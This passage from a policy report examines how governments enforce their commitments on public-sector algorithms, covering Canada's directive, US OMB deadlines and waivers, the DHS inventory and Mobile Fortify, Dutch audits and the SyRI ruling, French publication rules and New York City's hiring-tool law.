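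The fourth review began in 2024. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out its proposals, which would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode a system, and to use that record to correct problems. The record would be good evidence of changed conduct if outsiders could see it, but the proposals did not require departments to publish it.

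The same review proposed sending the Treasury Board Secretariat a confirmation of compliance before a system launches. The Secretariat's current guidance refers to a reporting duty under the same subsection number, so the proposal was probably adopted. The confirmation should help the Secretariat catch weak assessments, but it will do less about systems that were never assessed, because a team that overlooks the directive will overlook the confirmation too. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the current version of the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American AI risk framework to Canada.

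### Consequences for breach

The directive refers to a general framework for enforcing Treasury Board policies, with measures ranging from training and persuasion to financial penalties for individuals and limits on what an institution may do. By the third review, the Secretariat had not taken any disciplinary action under the directive.

In September 2023 an MP asked the government which departments or officials had broken the directive and what had happened to them. The immigration department replied that neither it nor any of its employees had been found in breach. It added that it had received a perfect score on the directive in the government's regular assessment of how well departments are managed. These answers are reassuring only if someone was checking for breaches. The Secretariat oversees compliance, but it also helps departments complete their assessments and depends on their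 cooperation, so it has reasons to prefer advice to punishment.

No sanction under the directive is publicly known. The 2024 proposals left out the section on consequences, but this may only have been tidying, since the general framework covers the directive along with other Treasury Board policies.

A department that skips the assessment can therefore expect, at worst, uncomfortable questions from the Secretariat and perhaps some press coverage. It can also keep using the system in the meantime, because the 2023 text has no equivalent of the US rule that agencies must stop using a high-impact system if its safeguards are not in place by the deadline.

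## Deadlines, stop-use rules and waivers: the United States

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave US agencies a year to put safeguards around their riskiest AI or stop using it. Unlike Canada's directive, this rule is supposed to make an agency that does nothing lose the system, so it is probably the strongest rule a government has tried on its own agencies.

The rule comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document that each high-impact use followed seven minimum practices:

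1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real use. An agency without access to the model or code must find another method, such as querying the system and observing the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
5. Ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
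6. Offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

If a use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. Phrases like "when appropriate" sometimes let an agency satisfy a practice by deciding that it doesn't apply.

The impact assessment requires the most work. It covers the system's expected benefits, its data, its costs and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies must be ready to report on all this to OMB, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments.

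### Ways to keep a system without the safeguards

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system on one of two grounds: following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad. The procedure is fairly strict, however, and an agency has easier ways to avoid the practices:

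| Route | Who decides | What the agency must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A risk assessment for that system, a written determination, a report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a yearly renewal |
| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer | A certification, with the practices applied "where practicable" |
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | Written documentation and a public summary |
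| Plain "not high-impact" label | The agency | No reason on the inventory form |

Only the waiver requires an agency to admit that a high-impact system in full use lacks a safeguard. It also takes the most paperwork, so agencies were likely to prefer the other routes.

FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed 20 agency compliance plans. All but three covered waivers in some detail, but no agency said it had granted one. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time.

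Who decides on waivers also matters. M-25-21 gives that decision to Chief AI Officers, whom it tells to promote AI adoption as well as oversee compliance. At Homeland Security, the chief information officer served as Chief AI Officer. An outsider would have less reason to be lenient but would know much less about the system.

### Two years' notice

Most of the practices M-25-21 required in 2025 were already in the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026). Both memoranda required impact assessments, testing, independent review, monitoring, staff training and human oversight, and both allowed waivers. The 2025 version dropped the duty to notify the public in plain language, the right to opt out and the specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination. It added the pilot exemption and the signature accepting the risk.

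Agencies therefore had two years to prepare for most of the work. Langevin worried that small agencies would still struggle because they lacked specialist staff. She cited the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as an example of a department with central AI governance and detailed inventories.

Agencies compiled the 2025 inventory before the deadline. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in it were missing risk information, but this figure does not cover what agencies did in the final weeks.

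Das and colleagues give more detail from the same inventory, using the files available in April 2026. Agencies had deployed about 227 high-impact uses and left the question on potential impacts blank for 102 of them, including 94 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies reported established operator training in only 18.1% of entries.

### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives results for fifteen, which fall roughly into four overlapping groups.

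| Response | Agency | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine fields on the practices for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| | Labor | All practices in place for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| | NASA | Proper safeguards in place for its one high-impact use |
| Stopped | Veterans Affairs | Retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
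| | Labor | Paused or discontinued any non-compliant uses, without giving a number |
| | NASA | Removed uses that did not meet the requirements, without giving a number |
| | State | Retired one pilot |
| Relabelled | Energy | Changed two deployed uses of Microsoft Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to not high-impact |
| | Environmental Protection Agency | Changed a records management system to not high-impact |
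| Silent | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply and no updated inventory |

Of the other four agencies, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had not identified any high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to terminate anything, but readers could not check this because its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

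Some agencies kept systems that still had gaps. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. Under the memorandum it should have switched the system off, but it told FedScoop that it was "coordinating across internal offices" to confirm the status of its AI. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about appeals. NASA's inventory contradicted its spokesperson: it listed the monitoring of the agency's high-impact use as in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

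Five stops are known, four at Veterans Affairs and one at State. Veterans Affairs had 94 deployed high-impact uses before the change and took about 4% of them out of deployment. That share is small, although it could also mean that most systems were good enough to keep. The inventories don't show whether the rule caused any of the five stops. State's inventory listed one use as retired, but a department spokesperson said none had been decommissioned, so that case may have been a pilot that ended.

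The relabelling may have been justified. Copilot is a general office assistant, and the laboratory that called it high-impact may have been too cautious. The same may be true of the records system. But both agencies changed the labels just as the high-impact label began to bring extra work, and an agency that corrects its mistakes only when doing so removes work will end up labelling too few uses high-impact.

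FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory. It exempted from independent review a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the review requirement apparently didn't apply to it anyway.

The five silent departments matter more than the rest of the table. Homeland Security had listed 51 high-impact uses in January, more than a tenth of the government's total. Justice has hundreds of AI uses, over half of them for law enforcement. Before the deadline, FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that several Justice Department agencies had not completed the required assessments. These are large departments, so a lack of specialist staff is a weaker excuse for them than for the small agencies Langevin had in mind.

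Homeland Security did have one unusual difficulty, a partial shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days. The shutdown could explain a late web page, but it is a poor reason to keep running systems without safeguards, because the rule included instructions for agencies that did not finish in time.

### Homeland Security's July inventory

Homeland Security posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. The update filled in most of the missing fields for the department's high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). If the department completed the practices after 3 April, it should have suspended the systems in the meantime, but the inventory does not show that it did.

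Several entries moved in ways that removed the duty to report:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) changed a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no justification and erased the risk information it had already published.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate capture tool back to the pilot stage and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". The tool had been operational since September 2025.
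- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deleted its entry for an assistant that had helped staff answer public queries since December 2024.

The licence plate tool is the most worrying, because the pilot exemption is meant for trials of limited scale and duration. A tool can become a trial again if an agency cuts back its use, but ICE did not report any cutback.

Other changes made the inventory more accurate. TSA reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, although it marked an appeal process as not applicable. ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. ICE's entry also named the supplier, the risks and the measures to reduce them.

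The department also retired three high-impact uses. One was Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person awaiting an immigration decision was to abscond. The others were an ICE tool for screening job applicants' résumés, which had started only in January, and a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water.

The retirement of Hurricane Score is the most significant change in the American record, since the tool had scored people for more than seven years. The department gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the deadline caused it. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. The résumé tool may also have been dropped for another reason. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI screening tool, possibly the same one, sent recruits to offices without training. The rule may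 have contributed in both cases by making weak tools harder to keep.

Homeland Security's largest exclusions came before the deadline. In January it had 46 uses in the "presumed high-impact but determined not" category, compared with 51 it accepted as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The 46 included ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps officers find people to arrest. The department reasoned that ELITE only produces addresses in a standard format.

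Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls it a fallacy to exclude a tool from the high-impact category because of human review. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a group that has used public records requests to obtain documents on the department's surveillance contracts. The memorandum partly supports her, stating that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". A thorough review can still keep a tool from being a principal basis for a decision, but the department would need to show how thorough its reviews are.

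### Mobile Fortify

The hardest test of the stop-use rule was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE and CBP officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. It went live on 20 May 2025, less than seven weeks after OMB issued the memorandum. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply, which was useful for existing systems, but an agency launched this new high-impact system during that year without completing the assessment required before deployment.

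In January 2026, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed ICE's version of the app as deployed and high-impact. It marked testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, the fail-safe, appeals and user feedback as "in-progress". ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the assessment, and that it had not tested the AI models behind the app, because CBP owns them. It referred readers to CBP's entry.

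By then ICE was using the app heavily. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, cites a WIRED report that ICE had used it 100,000 times by February 2026. The timeline also summarises an internal privacy document under which people cannot decline a scan and the government keeps their photographs for 15 years, even if there is no match.

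ICE had about nine weeks between the January inventory and the deadline to finish eight practices. After that, it could lawfully keep using the app only if it had finished them or obtained a waiver. Homeland Security published nothing in April, so the public could not tell whether ICE had finished the practices, obtained a waiver or stopped using the app. In June, Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* described Mobile Fortify as already deployed by both agencies, with a version intended for local police. Mobile Fortify was not among the retirements and downgrades that FedScoop reported in July.

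Outside pressure had not stopped the app either. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators had asked ICE to stop using it, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats objected in their *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* that ICE had deployed it while it was still a beta version. Neither group could force the agency to act. The department's inspector general announced an audit of biometric data security in February 2026, according to a letter from DHS OIG (2026) to two senators. Data security overlaps with the minimum practices, but storing a photograph securely does not prevent an agency from matching it to the wrong person. OMB is not known to have publicly ordered any agency to stop using Mobile Fortify or any other system that missed the deadline.

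Homeland Security's new AI directive, issued in September 2026, also lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale monitoring of individuals (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers require no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

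The effect on the minimum practices should be smaller than the criticism suggests, because a waiver under the directive must be consistent with government-wide policy, including M-25-21's requirements for yearly renewal and public summaries. The department's own additional rules have no such protection. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects any capable officer to find a way to explain away the conflict with other policies. She may well be right, since nobody outside the department has visibly enforced those policies.

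### Does a completed field show a completed practice?

Veterans Affairs made the biggest improvement of any agency at the deadline, at least on paper. It completed nine fields for each of 90 uses, or 810 answers. If one of the nine was the question on potential impacts, this update alone would cut the share of deployed high-impact uses with that field blank from 45% to about 4% across the government. A minister could then truthfully report that the gap had almost closed. But the counts would be the same whether the department had done the work months earlier and only recorded it in April, or staff had filled in the form quickly to meet the deadline.

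Many Justice Department entries have the same statement under every safeguard question, that the case owner had relied on the department's AI governance practices. The statement does not show what the owner tested or found.

An agency can meet a reporting requirement even by listing a practice as "in-progress." In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), although Mobile Fortify had not completed a single practice in that inventory. The auditors were checking whether the department had provided the information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet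 even minimal transparency standards.

A true answer about human oversight can also become false if the agency no longer has enough people to provide that oversight. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency could report adequate oversight in April, lose half its reviewers by autumn and not correct the entry until the next annual inventory.

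Completed fields still have some value. If an official writes that an appeal process exists, a journalist, an auditor or a person wrongly identified can test that claim. Officials may also be more reluctant to write something false than to write nothing, which probably explains why some were still giving the embarrassing but honest answer "in-progress" after the deadline.

Agencies already have better evidence. Each high-impact use should have an impact assessment with the independent reviewer's comments and a signature. Labor keeps its assessment forms in what it calls a secure repository. Unlike Canadian departments, US agencies do not have to publish the results. If they published only the signature dates, readers could compare them with the dates the systems went live. OMB does not need to wait for publication, because the memorandum lets it request the documentation at any time. It could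 start with the assessments behind 20 of the 90 Veterans Affairs entries.

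## Audits, courts and penalties

The White House budget office can ask a US agency for the assessment behind any entry in its inventory, but both answer to the same president. Auditors and courts are further removed from the agencies they check, and some laws also let the public enforce a commitment by requesting a document or making a complaint. These checks start in different ways and can force different things:

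| Check | What starts it | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| State auditor | The auditor's own choice of subject | Answers and documents, but no change to a system |
| Court | A lawsuit | An end to unlawful use |
| Publication statute with no active enforcer | A request from a member of the public | Disclosure, if the person persists |
| Fines that depend on complaints | A complaint to a regulator | Payment, if the regulator finds a breach |

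### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit is the country's state auditor, not a court of law. When it began examining algorithms, the government had no basic requirements to test them against, so the auditors wrote their own in 2021, in consultation with many public bodies. The requirements cover governance, data and models, privacy, and IT controls. The auditors then tested nine algorithms at nine organisations. Three met all the requirements, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

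The three algorithms that passed help decide whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to number plates, and flag welfare payments for municipalities to check. Evidently, the requirements can be met even for consequential tasks. The auditors chose algorithms partly because the risk of irresponsible use was high, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), so the failure rate of six out of nine is not an estimate for the whole government.

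An algorithm could also fail without treating people unfairly. Many of the faults were in IT controls, and six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. But the office that manages identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination.

The auditors could not order anyone to stop using an algorithm. The state secretary for digitisation asked departments to have their chief information officers and privacy officers decide whether the six algorithms could responsibly stay in use until the faults were fixed. All six stayed in use, according to the interior ministry's reply to the audit, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022).

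| Organisation | What its algorithm does | Response to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity data office | Checks passport photographs | Completed a missing data protection assessment and set requirements for its supplier |
| Enterprise agency | Rates the risk of applications for pandemic support | Fixed the privacy fault and added safeguards for three others |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps assess housing benefit claims | Signed an agreement accepting the risks |
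| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Rejected the auditors' framework |
| Migration directorate | Searches for foreigners who are already registered | Called the risks acceptable and promised to meet security standards by the end of 2022 |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Denied that the faults threatened anyone's rights |

Officials had reasonable arguments for keeping some of these systems. Without its risk model, the enterprise agency might have left struggling businesses waiting for support. The auditors themselves warned that switching off an algorithm can mean more manual work and fewer alerts to possible misuse. But the people who judged the risks acceptable worked for the government that wanted to keep the systems.

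The audit still had some effect. The identity data office said it carried out its data protection assessment because of the report, which is unusually direct evidence that an outside check caused a change. The audit changed what the office knew about its risks and how much control it had over a supplier, but the office kept using the algorithm.

### The police crime map

The police algorithm was the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, in use since October 2015. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, it divided an area into squares 125 metres wide. For each square it counted recent incidents of a given crime, such as burglary, and known suspects living nearby over 12 weeks. A statistical model turned these counts into the probability of another incident, and police teams saw the riskiest squares on a map.

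The auditors found that the police did not check the system for bias, although a model trained on police records can send officers back to the places they already policed most heavily. The police replied that CAS made predictions about areas, not individuals, and was therefore low risk. They also objected that the auditors had applied general privacy law instead of the separate act on police data.

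The minister asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks and said that a police working group was following up the audit, according to answers to MPs published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In later answers (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the minister sided with the police on the law. The police may well be right about the data protection assessment, since the act on police data did not require one until after CAS was in use. But their legal objection does not answer the finding on bias, because a missing check is a weakness under either law.

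The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. According to the minister's explanation in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the police had begun strengthening their oversight of AI about a year and a half earlier, CAS no longer met current standards, and fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. The minister also conceded that the system's exact operational value was unclear.

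The explanation does not mention the outside audit. The published failure may have made CAS harder to defend, or the new internal review may have reached the same conclusion independently. Even if the audit did help end CAS, that took three and a half years, during which people were still subject to the system.

The Algemene Rekenkamer's auditors returned to the police in 2026 to examine a different algorithm, iTrechter, which analyses data from sensors such as number plate cameras for signs of criminal behaviour. Their Dutch-language report on the justice ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, found that the police had wholly or partly controlled most of the 48 risks tested. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

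The police had never carried out a data protection assessment for iTrechter, although the law required one. They also did not track what the system's alerts led to, so nobody could say how many had been useful. CAS had lacked the same assessment in 2022, but in that case the police could argue that they did not need one. The auditors' report on iTrechter records a clear breach of the law but no penalty.

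### What auditors find by asking

An auditor's most useful power may be to ask questions that organisations feel obliged to answer. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* reports that all 70 organisations replied to the 2024 survey, which found that few of their 433 AI systems were in the Dutch register.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) adds what the organisations knew about these systems:

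- They had not weighed the risks against the opportunities for more than half of them.
- They did not know whether 35% of the systems in use were performing as expected, in some cases because they had never set goals.
- They had stopped using 141 systems, of which 82 had performed as expected or better.

Not every retired system is a success for oversight. Organisations dropped more than half of these systems even though they worked, for reasons such as a lack of staff to develop them further.

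The organisations classified most of their systems as minimal risk. The auditors pointed out that the organisations had an incentive to do so, because the EU's AI law adds requirements for high-risk systems. US agencies have the same incentive to avoid the high-impact label. The auditors mostly relied on the organisations' own answers, so the survey doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

Checking predictions against outcomes takes more work and can reveal much worse problems. Dutch probation services use an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year when advising judges and prosecutors. In February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported that OxRec had never predicted reoffending accurately, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). A complete register entry could have described how OxRec worked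 without showing that its predictions were inaccurate.

Auditors have little control over what happens after they make recommendations. Between 2015 and 2020, Dutch ministers made promises in response to 366 of the auditor's 590 recommendations, or 62%, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021). A later monitor, for 2023, found that ministers acted on 71% of recommendations. Neither figure is specific to algorithms.

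New York State's comptroller, its chief auditor, found in 2023 that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). A further audit in August 2026 criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies had become more open or that they had bought more tools. British parliamentary committees and the US Government Accountability Office also depend on governments responding to what they publish.

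### The judgment against SyRI

A Dutch court had powers that the auditors lacked. System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a legal instrument for detecting fraud in social benefits, allowances and taxes. It let public bodies combine the personal data they held and flag people for possible investigation. Civil society groups, led by a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, sued the state in 2018.

In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). A government may interfere with this right to pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, but the interference must be proportionate. The judges accepted the aim but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, largely because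 outsiders could not see or verify how SyRI selected people.

The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, according to the American Society of International Law. Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had submitted a brief criticising the system, and he called the judgment a "clear victory".

No algorithm commitment played a part in this. The national register did not open until almost three years later, and the claimants relied on a human rights treaty from 1950. Robodebt in Australia ended similarly, after the Federal Court found it unlawful under ordinary law. In both countries the law gave judges the power to act, and the government obeyed.

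Litigation is slow and selective. The first judgment on SyRI took about two years, and somebody had to know about the system, find the money and persuade a court to hear the case. SyRI was easier to challenge than most systems because it had its own legislation. A tool that an agency buys through an ordinary contract may leave no public trace.

Registers could help with that, since people cannot sue over a system they don't know exists. The judgment also gives agencies a practical reason to publish, because secrecy counted against the government in court. A system with a clear public explanation and a credible assessment should be easier to defend.

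### France's duty to publish

France's Digital Republic law requires all but small public bodies to publish the rules behind their main algorithms when those algorithms are the basis for decisions about individuals. But no authority is responsible for finding the bodies that don't publish. A person who wants the rules can ask for them and, if the body refuses, go to the commission on access to administrative documents. The commission's opinion is only advisory, so the person may then have to go to court.

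No reliable compliance rate is known, because each body decides for itself which of its algorithms are main ones and whether its decisions are based on them. The record shows that a government can require publication without finding out whether public bodies have published, but without a compliance rate it is impossible to tell whether a statute without an active enforcer works better than a charter.

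A related French rule has a more immediate consequence. When a public body decides something about an individual entirely by algorithm, it must tell the person so, and since July 2020 a decision without that notice has been void. This gives a person with a lawyer a reason to check for the notice. Public bodies can avoid the rule by having an official take part in the decision, and the rule does not cover the separate duty to publish.

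### New York City's fines for employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) uses fines to enforce transparency rules for software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. The law mainly concerns private companies, though it also covers city agencies when they hire staff. It does not cover agencies' use of algorithms to make decisions about the public, but it is still a useful test of whether penalties make a transparency rule work.

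An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

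The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement depends on complaints to the city's consumer and worker protection department.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers in late 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking for the required documents.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
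|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study could not show that any of them had. The researchers listed seven possible reasons why an employer's documents might be missing:

1. It does not use such a tool.
2. It uses one but has not heard of the law.
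3. It has decided that its tool is outside the law.
4. It is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has an audit but is withholding it to avoid legal trouble.
6. It sends notices to candidates privately, which the law allows.
7. It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are lawful. The third is the hardest to judge because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and the public cannot tell whether missing documents are a breach. The researchers called this "null compliance".

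When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had refrained from using its hiring tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. The law had changed that company's conduct, but a count of published audits would not show the change.

Employers also had a reason to prefer the fine. The theoretical maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a bad audit could help a candidate win a much larger discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which could mean that the tools were good or that employers hid bad results.

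For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

The state comptroller then audited enforcement of the law over its first two years. The December 2025 audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. Auditors phoned the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least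 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It could fix these faults, and it accepted most of the recommendations. But better call handling would not prompt complaints from candidates who do not know that software rejected them. The same is true of people who do not know that a government algorithm affected them. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need to choose which employers to investigate and require them to show which tools they use.

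### Embarrassment without fines

No agency is known to have been penalised for breaking an algorithm commitment. Canada's directive allows sanctions, but none is publicly known. The closest cases rest on other laws. In 2021, for example, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration under privacy law for unlawfully using nationality data in childcare benefit cases.

The lack of fines may matter less than it seems. When one public body fines another, the money mostly stays within the public sector, and the officials responsible seldom pay any of it. They may care much more about press coverage. In August 2023 the investigative website Follow the Money reported on a Dutch police algorithm that flagged people as likely to become violent. Those people could face more frequent arrests and searches and have money and expensive items confiscated. Within days the police said they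 would stop using the algorithm "immediately", according to Dutch News' *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023).

The same police force took more than three years to drop CAS after auditors failed it, and the audit may not have been the reason. The police dropped the violence tool within a week of a single article, although they may already have had doubts about it.

Publicity is unreliable, however. Senators, journalists and campaigners objected to Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for US immigration officers, but the agencies kept using it. In Australia, victims and legal experts complained about Robodebt for years before the government stopped it. In both cases the government wanted the system for a policy it was proud of, and most of the critics were people it was willing to upset. The Dutch police had much less to lose by dropping the violence tool,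 which experts had called statistically poor.

Registers and audits make it easier for journalists to find and report on problem systems, even when the bodies that run the registers and audits cannot impose penalties. An agency that expects a reporter to read its record may fix a problem before publishing, but it has less reason to do that, or to write an accurate record, if it expects no readers.

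## Whether the systems and decisions themselves change

Registers and inventories give the final description of a system but not the decisions that led to it, so they seldom show whether an agency changed anything before publishing. New Zealand signatories told reviewers that they had chosen simpler models, and a few US agencies stopped high-impact systems around the April 2026 deadline. Nobody can tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

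Researchers have studied this question by interviewing the officials who fill in registers and examining individual systems in detail. No published study appears to compare agencies under an algorithm commitment with similar agencies outside it. Such comparisons come from other fields, especially research on pollution.

### What registering does inside an agency

For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands. Some worked for public organisations that publish registers, and others for bodies that were supposed to use them, such as oversight authorities and independent watchdogs. She found that organisations were selective about what they disclosed, and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs found the registers useful. But registering a system made civil servants think again about its purpose, legal basis and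 risks. She concluded that registers were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise for public organizations", though not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

A presentation of interim results, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023), in *AI Registers for Public Organizations*, shows where this reflection could happen. Van Vliet studied six Dutch government organisations and broke their work into six steps:

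1. List the algorithms in use.
2. Classify them by risk.
3. Collect the documentation in an internal register.
4. Review each entry and rewrite it for the public.
5. Publish it.
6. Keep it up to date until the algorithm is retired.

Most of the benefit probably comes in the first three steps, before the public sees anything. A manager who has to name a tool's legal basis and can't has found a problem. Some of the organisations used the register this way, to govern their algorithms. Others treated it as a final step, and an official who fills in the form after a system goes live has much less left to reconsider.

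The evidence for this "disciplining effect" is limited. The interim results came from 20 interviews, only six of them with managers responsible for algorithms. The respondent quoted on the effect only predicted that it "would also apply to algorithms", and Nieuwenhuizen calls it "potential" in the published abstract. Interviews can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how many systems it altered, and officials have a reason to tell a researcher that the paperwork makes them think more carefully. Another respondent said that organisations wanted a register but did not provide the means or commitment to maintain it, so it became "a kind of token gesture".

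The Dutch markets regulator gives a more concrete example on NL Digital Government, a government website. It said the national register prompted it to update and expand its internal list of algorithms, and to ask whether they were up to standard. The account is believable, although it appears on a page that promotes the register. As far as readers can tell, the regulator changed only its list.

Watchdogs may have made little use of the entries because nobody had decided what the entries were for. One respondent recalled that the original goal was to let citizens verify that algorithms did not discriminate unlawfully. The goal had since become transparency in general, and the respondent could no longer say what information would achieve it. According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen also found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Her 5% figure for entries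 with a fundamental rights assessment means that a watchdog worried about discrimination would have found nothing on the subject in most entries. It is not a compliance rate, because some of the missing assessments may exist unpublished and many registered algorithms are probably too simple to need one.

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, a rise of 40%. Some entries are still incomplete, even in the category for "impactful" algorithms. The impact assessment field is blank for two tools in use, one that selects which residents may vote and another that picks out addresses to investigate for possible errors in the population records. A blank field could mean that the organisation judged an assessment unnecessary, never did one, or did one without recording it in the register.

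### A welfare tool and its register entry

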